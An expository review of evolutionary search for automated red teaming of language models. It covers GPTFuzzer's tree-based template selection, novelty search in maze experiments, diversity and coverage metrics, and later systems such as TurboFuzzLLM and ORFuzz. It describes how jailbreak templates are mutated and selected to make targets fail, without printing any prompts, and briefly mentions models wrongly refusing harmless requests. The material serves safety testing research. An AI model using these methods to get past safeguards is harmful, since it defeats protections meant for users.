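# Evolutionary search with inherited credit for automated red teaming

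## How evolution is used to search for model failures

Red teaming is probing an AI model for harmful or unwanted behaviour before other people run into it. Testers send a prompt to the model under test, called the target, and a judge decides whether the response counts as a failure and, if so, how severe it is. The judge can be a person, a classifier or a second language model.

In automated red teaming, software writes the prompts used to test a target model. Evolutionary methods keep a population of these prompts, make altered copies of some, score the target's responses to the copies, and make the next copies from those that score better. Some systems also reward a prompt for the success of its descendants, which is called inherited credit. It is an open question whether inherited credit leads a search to more kinds of failure or only to more cases of the kinds it has already found.

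The usual argument for automation is that writing tests by hand takes time and people repeat themselves. Mitra (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety*, writes that human testers converge on similar patterns. Shelar and Desell (2026), in *Diversifying Toxicity Search in Large Language Models Through Speciation*, write that manual practice probes "only a thin slice" of the possible prompts. Both papers offer these claims as motivation without measuring them. Automation alone doesn't solve the problem, because a language model that writes attacks also tends to write similar ones, as Mitra points out.

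### One turn of the loop

An evolutionary search begins with seeds, the starting prompts or scenarios. In a later paper, *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026), Shelar and Desell started every run from the same 50 prompts, sampled from four public collections of harmful questions, and stopped after 2,000 different prompts. The search repeats the same cycle until it stops.

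The search first chooses one or more parents from the stored prompts. A language model then writes a new prompt by rewriting one parent (mutation) or combining material from two (crossover). A language model can change a prompt's subject or framing and keep it readable, whereas random changes to letters or words would mostly produce nonsense. The software sends the new prompt to the target and passes the response to the judge. In Shelar and Desell's system, the judge is an OpenAI moderation classifier that scores the response from 0 to 1 for one category of harmful content. If the response is a refusal, the system multiplies that score by 0.85. The final score is the prompt's fitness, which the search uses to decide which prompts to keep and vary.

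The last step is to decide whether to keep the new prompt. The simplest rule is to replace the lowest-scoring member of the population if the new prompt scores higher. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) instead has the judge compare the response to the new prompt with the response to the stored prompt of the same type, and keeps whichever prompt drew the more unsafe response. The cycle then repeats with a new choice of parent.

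Each new prompt has known parents, so a run produces a family tree. A candidate, its ancestors and its descendants form a lineage. A fitness score, however, reflects only a single exchange. Language models usually choose words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal on one try and a failure on the next.

### The fitness landscape

A fitness landscape is a map of all possible prompts in which similar prompts are close together and the height at each point is that prompt's fitness. A search has information only about the slope near its current position. If it always moves uphill, it will reach a peak, though not necessarily the highest one.

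Evolutionary search has no basis for choosing which prompts to build on when they all score about the same. Mitra ran an evolutionary search against four models with a simple judge that looked for refusal phrases and gave 0 for a refusal, 0.4 for an ambiguous response and more for compliance. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, no strategy ever scored above 0.4, so no prompt was a better parent than any other. Mitra does not take this as proof that the model would withstand a larger search. The judge may also be partly responsible, since a finer scale could have separated responses that this one scored the same.

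Premature convergence happens when the population turns into near-copies of one solution before the search has explored the rest of the space. In a population of prompts, reproduction causes this. A prompt that succeeds early gets more offspring, the offspring resemble it and succeed too, and soon most of the available parents descend from it.

The clearest measurement of such narrowing comes from reinforcement learning, a related method that has no population and instead trains a single attacking model to earn reward. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, rewarded an attacker for success alone in three training runs. Tested on 26 harmful requests against a fixed defender, the attacker's first-try success rose from 4%, 0% and 0% to 73%, 58% and 81%. Meanwhile, the average distance between the attacks it wrote for a single request fell to 0.60 to 0.64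 of its starting value. The attacks also grew longer, and longer texts tend to be closer together on this measure. Among attacks of similar length, the figure was 0.67 to 0.72, so length explains some of the narrowing but probably not most of it. In two of the runs, the attacks became more varied before they narrowed. Evolutionary searches show a similar decline. In every version that Shelar and Desell ran, the 50 best prompts grew more alike as their scores rose, even in versions designed to maintain several groups of prompts.

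Another problem is a deceptive landscape, where higher scores lead away from the best solutions or from those nobody has discovered. Suppose a driver heading for a town across a river always takes the road that points most directly at it. The driver ends up on the bank opposite the town, with the bridge several miles back. Extra time does not help, because every move towards the bridge looks like a step backwards. One answer is novelty search, which ignores the score and selects candidates for being unlike anything found so far.

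### A parent's score and its descendants

Choosing parents by fitness can miss prompts whose descendants would score higher, because it assumes that good parents have good children. A parent's score measures only the parent, while its descendants explore the prompts around it. If scores are pictured as heights on a landscape, a prompt on top of a small hill has only lower neighbours, while a lower-scoring prompt partway up a large hill has some higher ones.

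Coarse scoring makes this worse. *EvoFlint* (Qiao, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026), whose system evolves plans for whole conversations, compares a plan that gets partial compliance from the target before a final refusal with one that is refused at every turn. A judge that records only success or failure gives both a zero, although the first is plainly the better starting point.

A hypothetical case shows how inherited credit changes which parents a search picks. Prompt A scores 0.8, and its best child also scores 0.8, with a failure the testers have seen many times. Prompt B scores 0.3, and most of its children score close to zero, but one scores 0.9 with a failure nobody has seen before. If the search picks parents in proportion to their own scores, it picks A eight times for every three times it picks B. If it adds the score of each parent's best child to the parent's weight, A has a weight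 of 1.6 and B has 1.2, so the ratio falls to four to three. If it adds the child's score only when the failure is new, A stays at 0.8 and B rises to 1.2, so the search picks B more often. The effect of inherited credit therefore depends largely on which successes earn it. A rule that credits ancestors for any success gives even more of the search budget to families that are already large, which leads toward premature convergence.

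*AlphaPetri*, a system for automated safety testing, assigns credit to ancestral lineages in this way. The broader idea that a prompt can be worth keeping for the prompts it leads to is older. Samvelyan and colleagues call stored prompts "stepping stones" because a prompt that works for one type of harm may need only a small change to work for another. Their system had a higher success rate than a version that ignored the stored prompts and wrote each new one from scratch, so ancestry helped. But the experiment did not test whether high-scoring parents had high-scoring children, and could not easily have done so, because the system drew parents from the store at random, regardless of score.

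### Four quantities

Papers on red teaming often use one number to represent several things. Attack success rate, severity, prompt diversity, and coverage should be kept separate.

The attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of listed harmful requests, on which the target fails according to the judge. Counting requests instead of attempts can change the result greatly. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a published comparison in which one attack method got a single response per request and its rival got 392, of which only the most promising counted. If a target fails on a request 1% of the time, the chance of at least one failure in 392 tries is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%. The judge's mistakes can also distort the measured rate. In a constructed example from the same paper, two targets both truly fail half the time, and the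 judge classifies 80% of each target's responses correctly. The measured rates are 46% and 60% because the judge errs in different directions on the two targets.

Severity is how bad the failure is. Qiao and colleagues score it separately from reliability because a prompt that reliably draws out something mildly improper needs a different repair from one that rarely works but then draws out something dangerous. A broad search can also be shallow. In the experiments of *T-MAP* (2026) on AI agents that use software tools, a comparison method that only mutated prompts reached many combinations of risk and attack style, but mostly with weak successes.

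Prompt diversity is how much the test prompts differ from one another. Coverage is the share of a set of failure types that the search has reached, so it is undefined until someone specifies the set. Greater diversity does not necessarily mean greater coverage. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) warns that pushing prompts apart in meaning need not produce different attack styles or risk categories. Shelar and Desell add that two prompts may do the same job with no words in common, or ask for opposite things in nearly the same words.

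A search with a higher success rate can find fewer distinct vulnerabilities. *ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents against instructions hidden in the material they read, and counted each distinct combination of consequence, method and location as one vulnerability. A version of its search that only followed up promising leads succeeded in 45.5% of tests and found 24 vulnerabilities. A version that only explored succeeded in 40.0% of tests but found 81. The full system, which combined the two approaches, did best on both measures, succeeding in 52.4% of tests and finding 96 vulnerabilities.

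### Measures of diversity

Mean pairwise embedding distance measures how much the prompts differ in meaning. An embedding model turns each prompt into a list of numbers, and prompts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine distance between two prompts is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their lists, and the measure averages this distance over all pairs. The values depend on the embedding model and on convention (Shelar and Desell halve the distance, Tava does not), so they are nearly useless for comparing different studies, though useful within one.

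The next two measures apply to failures already sorted into K kinds, where pᵢ is the share in kind i. Shannon evenness is −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ divided by ln K. It is 1 when all kinds are equally common and 0 when every failure is of the same kind. The Simpson index, in the form He and colleagues use, is 1 − Σ pᵢ², the chance that two failures drawn at random are of different kinds. Some papers, including *Diversifying Multi-aspect Search Results Using Simpson's Diversity Index* (2021), use the same name for the chance that the two are of the same kind, so a lower number means more diversity. Evenness is more sensitive to rare kinds than the Simpson index, which depends mostly on the most common kinds.

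Suppose testers list five kinds of failure: insults, leaks of private data, false medical advice, biased hiring advice and help with fraud. Three searches send ten prompts each.

| Search | Failures of each kind | Attack success rate | Coverage | Shannon evenness | Simpson index (chance of two different kinds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 90% | 1 of 5 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 5, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 90% | 5 of 5 | 0.81 | 0.64 |
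| C | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 50% | 5 of 5 | 1 | 0.80 |

Search A has a success rate of 90%, but all nine of its successful prompts reveal the same failure, that the target can be made to insult people. The prompts might cover nine different subjects, such as cooking and football, so their mean embedding distance could be high even though the failures are all of one kind. Evenness also depends on the choice of K. If nine failures split five to four between two kinds, evenness is 0.99 when K counts only the kinds found and 0.43 when K counts all five on the list.

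The fourth measure, the share of archive cells filled, applies to searches that store their candidates in a grid, such as those built on MAP-Elites, which keeps the best candidate for each cell. This share doesn't always measure coverage of failures, because a cell may describe the prompt rather than the failure, and a prompt can fill a cell without making the target fail. *Manifold of Failure* (Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) sorted prompts into a grid of 625 cells by how indirect they were and how much authority their author claimed. Against GPT-5-Mini, the search filled 72% of the cells, but none held a response above the threshold for a failure. Against Llama-3-8B, the more vulnerable model, it filled only 63%, but 370 of those 394 cells held failures.

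### Maps of a model's weaknesses

Evolutionary red-teaming papers appeared regularly through 2026, and several describe their output as a map. Munshi and colleagues offer "global maps" of model behaviour, Mitra offers an "illuminated vulnerability map", and Qiao and colleagues argue that red teaming should produce maps instead of attacks. *Distributed Quality-Diversity Search for Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) also calls for covering distinct harmful behaviours as well as finding strong attacks.

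A map of failures can mislead more than a list because readers may assume its blank areas are safe. Mitra's search filled 36 of 216 cells. In that archive, even a prompt that the target refuses fills an empty cell, so the 180 blanks are combinations the search never tried. He and colleagues mark untested combinations separately from those where attacks failed, and they do not treat a failed attack as proof of security. A safety team would also want to know the missing mass, which is the probability that the next test reveals a kind of failure not yet seen. A count of filled cells does not provide that probability.

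## The maze experiments: when following the score leads the wrong way

*Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) used a simulated robot in a maze to compare a search that rewards getting close to the goal with one that ignores the goal. The maze then became the usual example of a deceptive landscape. Researchers still use such mazes to test new methods, as in *Novelty Search with Cross-Task Collaborative Discovery* (2026).

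### The robot and the two mazes

Lehman and Stanley evolved the small neural network that steers the robot. Six sensors give the network the distance to the nearest obstacle in different directions, and four more give the rough direction of the goal. The network's outputs turn the robot and drive it forwards or backwards. The robot moves for a fixed time and solves the maze if it finishes within five units of the goal.

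Every version of the experiment used NEAT, an evolutionary method that starts with small networks and gradually adds neurons and connections. The population held 250 networks, and a run ended at the first solution or after 250,000 evaluations, where one evaluation is one robot's attempt. The versions differed only in how they scored the networks:

- The objective-based search used a constant minus the straight-line distance from the robot's final position to the goal.
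- Novelty search used the distance from the robot's final position to the places where other robots had finished.
- The control gave every network a random score, to check whether novelty search was just random wandering.

Both mazes have dead ends where the robot is close to the goal but blocked by a wall. In the medium maze, a robot can score higher than it would in a dead end by getting partway along a more difficult, winding path. In the hard maze, it must first pass through areas where the score is much lower.

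| Maze | Selection | Runs solved, of 40 | Mean evaluations to a solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | Novelty | 40 | 18,274 |
| Medium | Objective | 40 | 56,334 |
| Medium | Random | 21 | not given |
| Hard | Novelty | 39 | 35,109 |
| Hard | Objective | 3 | not given |
| Hard | Random | 4 | not given |

Distance to the goal guided the search slowly but usably in the medium maze, but in the hard maze it helped no more than a random score. (A later passage of the paper gives the objective-based search 4 successes instead of 3, but the conclusion is the same.) The success counts alone can't show that the score misled the search, since a useless score would have produced the same result. The robots' final positions are better evidence. In typical runs, the objective-based search left robots clustered in and around the dead ends, while novelty search spread them through the maze.

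The objective-based search failed even though NEAT protects variety. NEAT groups networks by structure and shares fitness within each group, which gives unusual networks time to develop. But two networks with different structures can steer a robot into the same dead end, just as two differently worded prompts can expose the same failure.

Novelty search also did better outside mazes. Lehman and Stanley evolved controllers for a simulated two-legged robot, running each method 50 times. Novelty search produced robots that travelled 4.04 metres on average in 15 seconds, compared with 2.88 metres for a search that rewarded distance.

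### The novelty score

To measure novelty, a search needs a behaviour descriptor, meaning the features by which it compares candidates. In the maze, the descriptor was the robot's final position. The novelty score ρ of a candidate x is its mean distance to its k nearest neighbours:

ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

Here μ₁ is the nearest neighbour, μ₂ the next nearest, and so on. The neighbours come from the current population and from an archive of earlier candidates that scored above a threshold when they first appeared. Lehman and Stanley set k to 15 and used the squared straight-line distance.

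In a small invented maze, measured in metres, the goal is at (2, 10), just behind the end wall of a dead end. Five earlier robots finished at (2, 9), (3, 9), (2, 8), (6, 3) and (9, 2), the first three of them in the dead end. A new robot's novelty is the mean of the squared distances to its k = 3 nearest neighbours. Robot X stops in the dead end at (3, 8), where those squared distances are 1, 1 and 2, so its novelty is 4/3 (about 1.3). Robot Y stops at (8, 5), where they are 8, 10 and 41, so its novelty is 59/3 (about 19.7). An objective-based search ranks X higher because it is 2.2 metres from the goal and Y is 7.8 metres away. Novelty search ranks Y higher because its novelty is about 15 times that of X.

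If the archive threshold is 6, Y goes into the archive. A later robot that stops at (8, 4) now has neighbours at squared distances of 1, 5 and 5, so it scores only 3.7. It would have scored 20 if it had arrived before X and Y. Each discovery therefore lowers the score for stopping nearby. Once robots have stopped throughout the easily reached parts of the maze, a network can score well only by getting its robot past an obstacle that stopped the others, which takes better steering.

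### Why the descriptor matters so much

Final position is a good descriptor for this task because the goal is a position. In an enclosed maze, a search that keeps finding new final positions will eventually reach the goal. The designer used knowledge of the task to choose the descriptor, even though the score doesn't include the goal.

Lehman and Stanley tested this by changing the descriptor in the hard maze. First they lengthened it to as many as 400 numbers by recording the robot's position up to 200 times per attempt. Performance did not drop significantly. Then they made it coarser by laying a grid over the maze and treating all robots that finished in the same square as identical. They tried 24 grid sizes with 40 runs each, and all but 4 of the 960 runs solved the maze within 500,000 evaluations. The slowest grid, with 16 squares, took 117,107 evaluations on average, about three times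 as many as the original descriptor.

Describing each robot by its distance from the goal was the change that seriously hurt novelty search, which then solved the maze in only 11 of 40 runs. The amount of detail in the descriptor mattered less than which robots it treated as the same. This descriptor treats robots as the same if they are equally far from the goal, even on opposite sides of the maze, so it may not distinguish a robot partway along the right route from one stuck in a dead end.

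A later study from the same university, *Quality Diversity* (2016), compared two descriptors in larger mazes with several routes to the goal. One was the robot's final position, and the other was the compass direction it mostly faced in each fifth of its run. The second is poorly aligned with the task, because a robot can produce every possible sequence of directions without reaching the goal, so finding new behaviour doesn't tend to lead to better behaviour. The experiment ran 15 search methods 20 times in each maze. In the two harder mazes, every method guided only by direction made less progress than plain objective-based search, and every method that used final position made more. This was true even of methods that also rewarded closeness to the goal. Searching for variety in a poorly aligned descriptor can therefore do worse than following a misleading score.

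The variety people want may not be aligned with the task. A safety team, for example, may want its test prompts to cover a range of topics or tones whether or not that range leads to failures. For such cases, *Quality Diversity* proposes combining two descriptors, one for the variety wanted and one aligned with the task. In the maze experiments, the best of these combined searches was among the top methods at collecting good robots of many directional types. The paper also suggests testing whether a descriptor is aligned by running novelty search with that descriptor alone and seeing whether it beats objective-based search.

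A well-filled archive does not replace this check. The usual summary of a quality-diversity archive is the QD score, the sum of the best results in each cell. Feiden and Garcke (2023) found it a poor predictor of whether a set-up would solve a maze.

### When there are too many ways to be new

The main objection to novelty search is that a large space contains endless new behaviors of no interest. Lehman and Stanley produced this problem by removing two outer walls from the hard maze. Robots could then earn high novelty scores by driving into the empty space outside, each in a slightly different direction. Novelty search lost its advantage in this maze, solving it in 5 of 100 runs compared with 2 for objective-based search, a difference too small to be significant.

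This result seems to conflict with the success of the 400-number descriptor, which also created a huge space. The difference is probably how easily a robot could do something new. Inside the walls, it had to steer well to do most of the things no robot had done before, while outside them it only had to keep going. Lehman and Stanley also credit the descriptor's success to NEAT, which tries simple networks before complex ones and so reaches orderly behaviour before chaotic behaviour. A search that uses a language model to rewrite prompts has no such built-in order, so that success may not carry over.

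If the archive is too small, the search can also lose its record of where it has been and cycle through the same areas. Lehman and Stanley capped the archive at 250 entries, overwriting the oldest, and still solved the enclosed hard maze in all 40 runs. But *BR-NS* (2021) warns that cycling can occur in spaces with more dimensions if the archive is too small.

Novelty search also does worse as mazes get harder. In the tuning experiments of *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017), it succeeded 49 times in the medium maze and 48 times in the hard one, but at its best settings only 39 times in a "very hard" maze and 24 times in an "extremely hard" one. Its defenders reply that searching by objective does even worse. *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* argues from experiments on increasingly difficult problems that the more ambitious an objective is, the less information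 its slope provides.

One remedy for wandering is a minimal criterion, a basic requirement that a candidate must meet to earn credit for novelty. In the open maze, the requirement could be that the robot stays inside. Lehman and Stanley tested the idea in two maze experiments, where it produced solutions more consistently than either plain novelty search or objective-based search. But someone has to choose the criterion, and one that is too strict would discard the stepping stones that novelty search is meant to keep.

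Another remedy is local competition, in which candidates compete on quality only with others like themselves. In *Evolving a Diversity of Creatures through Novelty Search and Local Competition*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) evolved virtual animals and rewarded them for moving as far as possible. The descriptor was the animal's height, mass and number of active joints, which do not measure its ability to move. Each animal received a novelty score and a second score for how many of its 15 nearest neighbours it outperformed, so a short, heavy animal competed on distance only with other short, heavy animals.

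They compared four set-ups, with 15 runs each. Novelty alone produced many body types that could not move effectively. Fitness alone usually ended with one body type. Novelty combined with competition across the whole population produced the fastest animal but also tended to settle on one body type. Local competition kept about as much variety as novelty alone and made the best use of the different body types, though its fastest animal was slower. That seems a good trade for red teaming, where a list of different failures is usually worth more than one extreme failure. Qiao and colleagues' EvoFlint applies the same method to conversation plans.

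### Are prompt landscapes deceptive?

Lehman and Stanley call a problem deceptive if a reasonable evolutionary search that follows the score won't reach the goal in a reasonable time. This definition covers two situations that matter differently for red teaming. Following the score may lead away from the goal, as in the hard maze, or the score may be flat and give the search no direction.

There is good evidence of flat regions. Mitra's search encountered one on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (2026) describes another in training a model to write attacks, where nearly all of the model's early prompts get a refusal and a reward of zero.

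Novelty search can keep moving across a flat region only if the descriptor still varies there. If the descriptor comes from the target's responses and every response is the same refusal, all candidates are equally novel and novelty can't guide the search either. A descriptor taken from the prompt avoids this, but it may be poorly aligned with the goal, like the compass directions in the maze. That would explain why Munshi and colleagues' search filled most of its grid on GPT-5-Mini without finding a failure, although the model might also have few failures of that kind. Prompts also resemble the maze with its outer walls removed, since a language model can write new ones forever without getting any closer to a failure.

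It is less clear whether following the score ever leads the search away from a real failure. Many systems reward partial compliance. *TRAP* (2026), for example, uses a graded reward instead of pass or fail. This helps if partial compliance is a step towards full failure, but in the maze, a dead end next to the goal also counted as partial success. Similarly, a target might readily give a vague, harmless answer and never go further, however the prompt changes. Prompts that drew this answer would outscore those the target refused and take over the population, even if the only route to a real failure began with a refused prompt.

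The closest evidence from attacks on language models is *Breadth Beats Depth* (2026), which finds that a common average score can be an unreliable guide and that deeper greedy search can miss promising regions. However, its method follows gradients and does not evolve prompts. He and colleagues' comparison of search strategies is weaker support than it looks, because the version that only followed promising leads still found failures, but fewer kinds of them. This is premature convergence, which can happen even when the score is not deceptive.

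Researchers have begun to measure the landscapes of prompts written for ordinary tasks. *SAGE* (2026) used between 58 and 96 prompts for each of three tasks to measure how far apart in meaning two prompts can be before the accuracy of one no longer helps predict the accuracy of the other. This distance was about 0.65 for one task and 0.17 to 0.18 for the other two, so the first landscape was much smoother. The sample contained only prompts that had reached the search's top group, so it doesn't show the landscape among low-scoring prompts. In related work, *Fitness Landscape of Large Language Model-Assisted Automated Algorithm Search* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied searches in which language models write algorithms, and found rugged landscapes with many peaks across six tasks and six models.

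Neither study settles the question, because ruggedness and deception are different properties. In the hard maze, the score changes smoothly with the robot's final position, yet following it still leads the robot into a dead end. A limited search of the literature from 2025 and 2026 found no study that measures deception among red-teaming prompts, so deception in this setting has so far only been inferred from mazes and from searches that got stuck.

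To measure deception directly, researchers could compare each prompt's score with the number of rewrites separating it from a known failure. If high-scoring prompts tended to be further away, the landscape would be deceptive. This requires knowing the failures in advance, so it would work best on a target with planted failures. A simpler test is to repeat Lehman and Stanley's control and choose parents at random with the same budget. If choosing by score found no more kinds of failure than random choice, the score would be a poor guide, but the landscape could be either flat or deceptive. Family trees from past runs are another clue, since weak seeds sometimes produce strong descendants, as they did in GPTFuzzer, a red-teaming system that passes reward back to a prompt's ancestors.

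## GPTFuzzer: passing reward back to ancestors

*GPTFUZZER* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) attacked models that are now long out of date, so its success rates are out of date too. It is still useful because it ran the same search with four different rules for choosing which prompt to vary next.

GPTFuzzer evolves templates, which are texts with a blank where any harmful question can go. Yu and colleagues started with 77 templates that people had written and shared online. In each round, GPTFuzzer picks a template, has ChatGPT write a variant, fills the blank with each question from a list and sends the resulting prompts to the target. The variant's score is the share of questions on which the target fails. GPTFuzzer adds the variant to the pool only if the target fails on at least one question.

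### Tree search in software fuzzing

Fuzzing tests software by feeding it many random or partly random inputs and watching for crashes. A fuzzer keeps a pool of inputs, picks one, alters it and runs the program on the result. If the altered input causes a crash or reaches code that no earlier input reached, the fuzzer adds it to the pool. The pool soon holds more inputs than the fuzzer has time to vary, so its results depend heavily on which ones it picks.

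Older fuzzers scored each input separately, for example by its size or by how rarely other inputs reached the same code. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Evolutionary Mutation-based Fuzzing as Monte Carlo Tree Search*, point out that this can trap a fuzzer in one region of a program, because every input that reaches a little more of that region gets high priority. Their fuzzer, AlphaFuzz, links each input to the one it came from, forming a family tree. Relatives tend to explore neighbouring parts of the program because a small change to an input usually leaves most of its path through the code unchanged.

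AlphaFuzz picks an input by Monte Carlo tree search. It walks down the tree from the root, choosing the most promising branch at each fork, and afterwards updates every node it passed through. A branch earns reward when its members reach code that sibling branches have not, so ancestors get credit for what their descendants reach.

Across ten 24-hour runs on each of 18 programs, AlphaFuzz found 53 distinct bugs, while the best of four rival fuzzers found 41. It reached significantly more code than AFL, the standard fuzzer to which Zhao and colleagues added the tree, in 7 of the 18 programs.

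GPTFuzzer kept the tree but changed the reward. Yu and colleagues could see only the target's replies, which don't show whether a prompt has reached anything new inside the model, so they rewarded successful attacks. A template therefore gets the same reward whether its variants keep causing the same failure on the same questions or succeed on new ones.

### The upper-confidence rule

The simpler of GPTFuzzer's two reward-based rules has no tree. It gives each template in the pool a score and picks the highest:

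score = r̄ + c × √(2 ln N / (n + 1))

Here r̄ is the template's average reward so far, n is the number of times the search has picked it, N is the total number of rounds, and c is a constant that sets the weight of the second term, a bonus for templates the search has rarely tried.

Suppose c is 0.5 and the search has run for 100 rounds. Template A has an average reward of 0.30 over 24 tries and a bonus of 0.30, so its score is 0.60. Template B has an average reward of 0.10 over 3 tries, but its bonus is 0.76, so its score is 0.86 and the search picks B. B's bonus shrinks with each try, so if its average stays at 0.10, the search returns to A after six more tries.

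The reward for picking a template is the score of the variant made from it, so r̄ measures how well a template's children do. This rule already gives a template inherited credit, but only from its children. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, a system that evolves coding agents, scores a candidate by all its descendants.

Yu and colleagues worried that the rule would keep selecting templates from the lineage of an early success. The way the pool grows probably makes this worse, because each successful variant enters as an untried template with a large bonus. A productive family soon has many candidates for the next pick, while an unproductive one still has only one.

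### The tree rule step by step

GPTFuzzer's main rule, called MCTS-Explore, arranges the templates in a family tree. One round works as follows:

1. The search starts at the root, an empty node whose children are the original templates.
2. It gives each child an upper-confidence score, with N now counting visits to the parent, and moves to the child with the highest score.
3. With probability p, it stops and picks that template. Otherwise it repeats the second step among the template's own children, until it stops or reaches a template that has none.
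4. ChatGPT writes a variant of the chosen template, and the system tests it on the target.
5. The search updates the average reward and visit count of every node on the path from the root to the chosen template. A successful variant joins the tree as a new child.

Step 3 lets a template produce more variants after its first success. Standard tree search would prevent this because it always continues to a node without children. With p at 0.1, about 41% of walks along sufficiently long paths would stop within the first five levels. AlphaFuzz instead places a copy of each parent among its children so that the search can still choose the parent.

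When a variant succeeds, the amount each node on the path receives is:

credit = max(reward − α × path length, β)

The constant α is a penalty that reduces the credit for a success at the end of a long path, so that the search doesn't keep extending one lineage. The constant β is a minimum that keeps the credit for a success above zero, however deep it is in the tree. If the variant fails, the credit is zero and the averages along the path fall.

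Suppose α is 0.1, β is 0.2, and the path has three nodes, running from the root to an original template A and then to its child B. A variant of B succeeds on 60 of 100 questions, so the reward is 0.6 and the credit is max(0.6 − 0.3, 0.2) = 0.3. Before the update, A averaged 0.10 over nine visits and B averaged 0.10 over one. A's average becomes (9 × 0.10 + 0.3) / 10 = 0.12, and B's becomes (0.10 + 0.3) / 2 = 0.20.

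Both templates received the same 0.3, and a great-grandparent on a longer path would receive it too. B's average rose more only because B had fewer earlier results to average with the new one. *AlphaPetri* instead gives less credit to more distant ancestors.

Because of the minimum, a variant of B that succeeded on 3 questions would, with these constants, earn 0.2 for each node on the path, the same as one that succeeded on 50. *ORFuzz* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adapts the tree rule and multiplies the reward by max(β, 1 − 0.1 × l), where l appears to be the depth in the tree. A stronger success then always earns more than a weaker one at the same depth.

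Judging errors could make the side effect worse. GPTFuzzer's judge, a small classifier trained on hand-labelled responses, misclassified 2.7% of harmless responses as successful attacks in a validation test. If such errors fell at random, a useless template tested on 100 questions would have a 94% chance of at least one false success, which would add it to the pool and give its ancestors the minimum reward. The real chance is probably lower, since plain refusals are easier to recognise than the average harmless response, but a single error in 100 would still be enough.

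### The comparison on Llama-2

Yu and colleagues compared the selection rules on Llama-2-7B-Chat, a Meta model that had resisted most of the human-written templates. Each rule started from all 77 templates and was allowed 50,000 queries. Each new template used 100 queries, one for each question, so this was enough for 500 new templates. Top-1 success is the share of questions on which the best template worked. Top-5 success is the share on which at least one of the best five worked.

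| Selection rule | Top-1 success | Top-5 success |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 37% | 55% |
| Round-robin (each template in turn) | 29% | 59% |
| Upper-confidence, no tree | 55% | 81% |
| Tree (MCTS-Explore) | 60% | 87% |

Even random choice improved on the original templates, which had scored 20% for top-1 success and 47% for top-5. Most of the further gain came from replacing random choice with the upper-confidence rule, which uses past rewards. This added 18 points to top-1 success and 26 to top-5, and the tree then added another 5 and 6.

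The tree rule's 5-point advantage is weak evidence that the tree helps. Yu and colleagues report one figure for each rule and no variation between runs, although runs must differ because ChatGPT chose its words partly at random when it wrote variants. The differences may be large, judging by another experiment in which they ran the tree rule with several starting pools. Top-1 success was 47% when they started with the 30 templates that had worked against Llama-2 at least once, and 53% when they started with the 47 templates that had never worked. There is no obvious reason why proven templates should be a worse start than failed ones. If that 6-point gap is due to chance, the tree's 5-point advantage could be too. Zhao and colleagues used ten runs per program and significance tests, which is a better way to make such comparisons.

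Even if the advantage is real, the comparison doesn't show that inherited credit caused it. Unlike the upper-confidence rule, the tree rule passes credit to every ancestor, compares templates only with their siblings, sometimes stops early, and applies the penalty and the minimum. The first two changes may have opposite effects. Crediting ancestors sends the search back to successful families, but comparing siblings makes a family compete as one branch at the top of the tree, however many members it has. Researchers could isolate the effect of inherited credit by keeping the tree and updating only the chosen template.

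Yu and colleagues also drew the family trees that each rule produced. Random choice and round-robin gave fairly balanced trees, with variants spread across many of the original templates. The upper-confidence rule gave an extremely lopsided tree, with most of the effort going to a few lineages. MCTS-Explore fell in between. It tried more of the original templates than the upper-confidence rule did, then grew the promising branches further. This fits the idea that the tree limits large families.

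Templates from different ancestors may still work in the same way, so a balanced family tree does not guarantee a varied set of failures. This similarity would not be detectable from either success measure. Top-5 success comes closest, because five templates that worked on the same questions would score no better than one. But it counts only the questions answered, and five near-copies could still score higher than one if they happened to work on different questions. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their templates often share expressions and structure and that the system struggles to find new patterns of attack.

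### Later tests of seed selection

Several papers from 2025 retested selection rules on newer models, with mixed results for the tree. In *TurboFuzzLLM*, Goel, Wu and colleagues (2025) rebuilt GPTFuzzer at Amazon and replaced the tree with a flat rule that learns which templates have succeeded. With 4,000 queries and 200 harmful questions, their full system succeeded on 98% of the questions against GPT-4o and found 38 working templates. Putting the tree back cut these figures to 72% and 14 templates. The original GPTFuzzer succeeded on 28% with the same number of queries.

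This is the reverse of the 2023 result, but the query budget may explain it. With 4,000 queries, a search that tests every template on all 200 questions can test only 20 templates, which is barely enough for a tree to grow a second level. Goel and colleagues made room for more templates by abandoning any that failed on the first tenth of the questions. This mattered far more than the selection rule, and success fell to 31% without it. Their figures also seem noisy. Success was 76% when they removed their new rules for choosing both mutations and templates, slightly higher than when they removed only the template rule.

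The study most relevant to diversity is Zhang and colleagues' ORFuzz, which searches for harmless requests that a model wrongly refuses, rather than harmful ones it answers. It sorts more than 300 possible seeds into eight safety categories, such as data privacy and extremism, and makes the categories the first level of the tree. They argue that with so many seeds, GPTFuzzer's selection rule behaves much like random choice, presumably because most of the search goes to trying each seed for the first time.

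ORFuzz generated 450 tests for each of five open models with between about 4 and 9 billion parameters. Replacing its tree-based seed selection with random selection cut the average share of tests that drew a wrongful refusal from 6.98% to 4.36%, but hardly changed the variety of the tests. Their average similarity was 0.308 with the tree and 0.313 without it, and both versions found failures in all eight categories.

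That result needs some caution because every version of ORFuzz reached all eight categories, so the category count could not have shown an advantage for any of them. A finer list of failure types might have. The failure counts are also small, at roughly 31 per model with the tree and 20 without. Nearly half of the total gain came from Llama-3.1, where replacing the tree with random choice cut the rate from 16.00% to 9.78%, while the rate on Phi-3.5 stayed at 1.33%.

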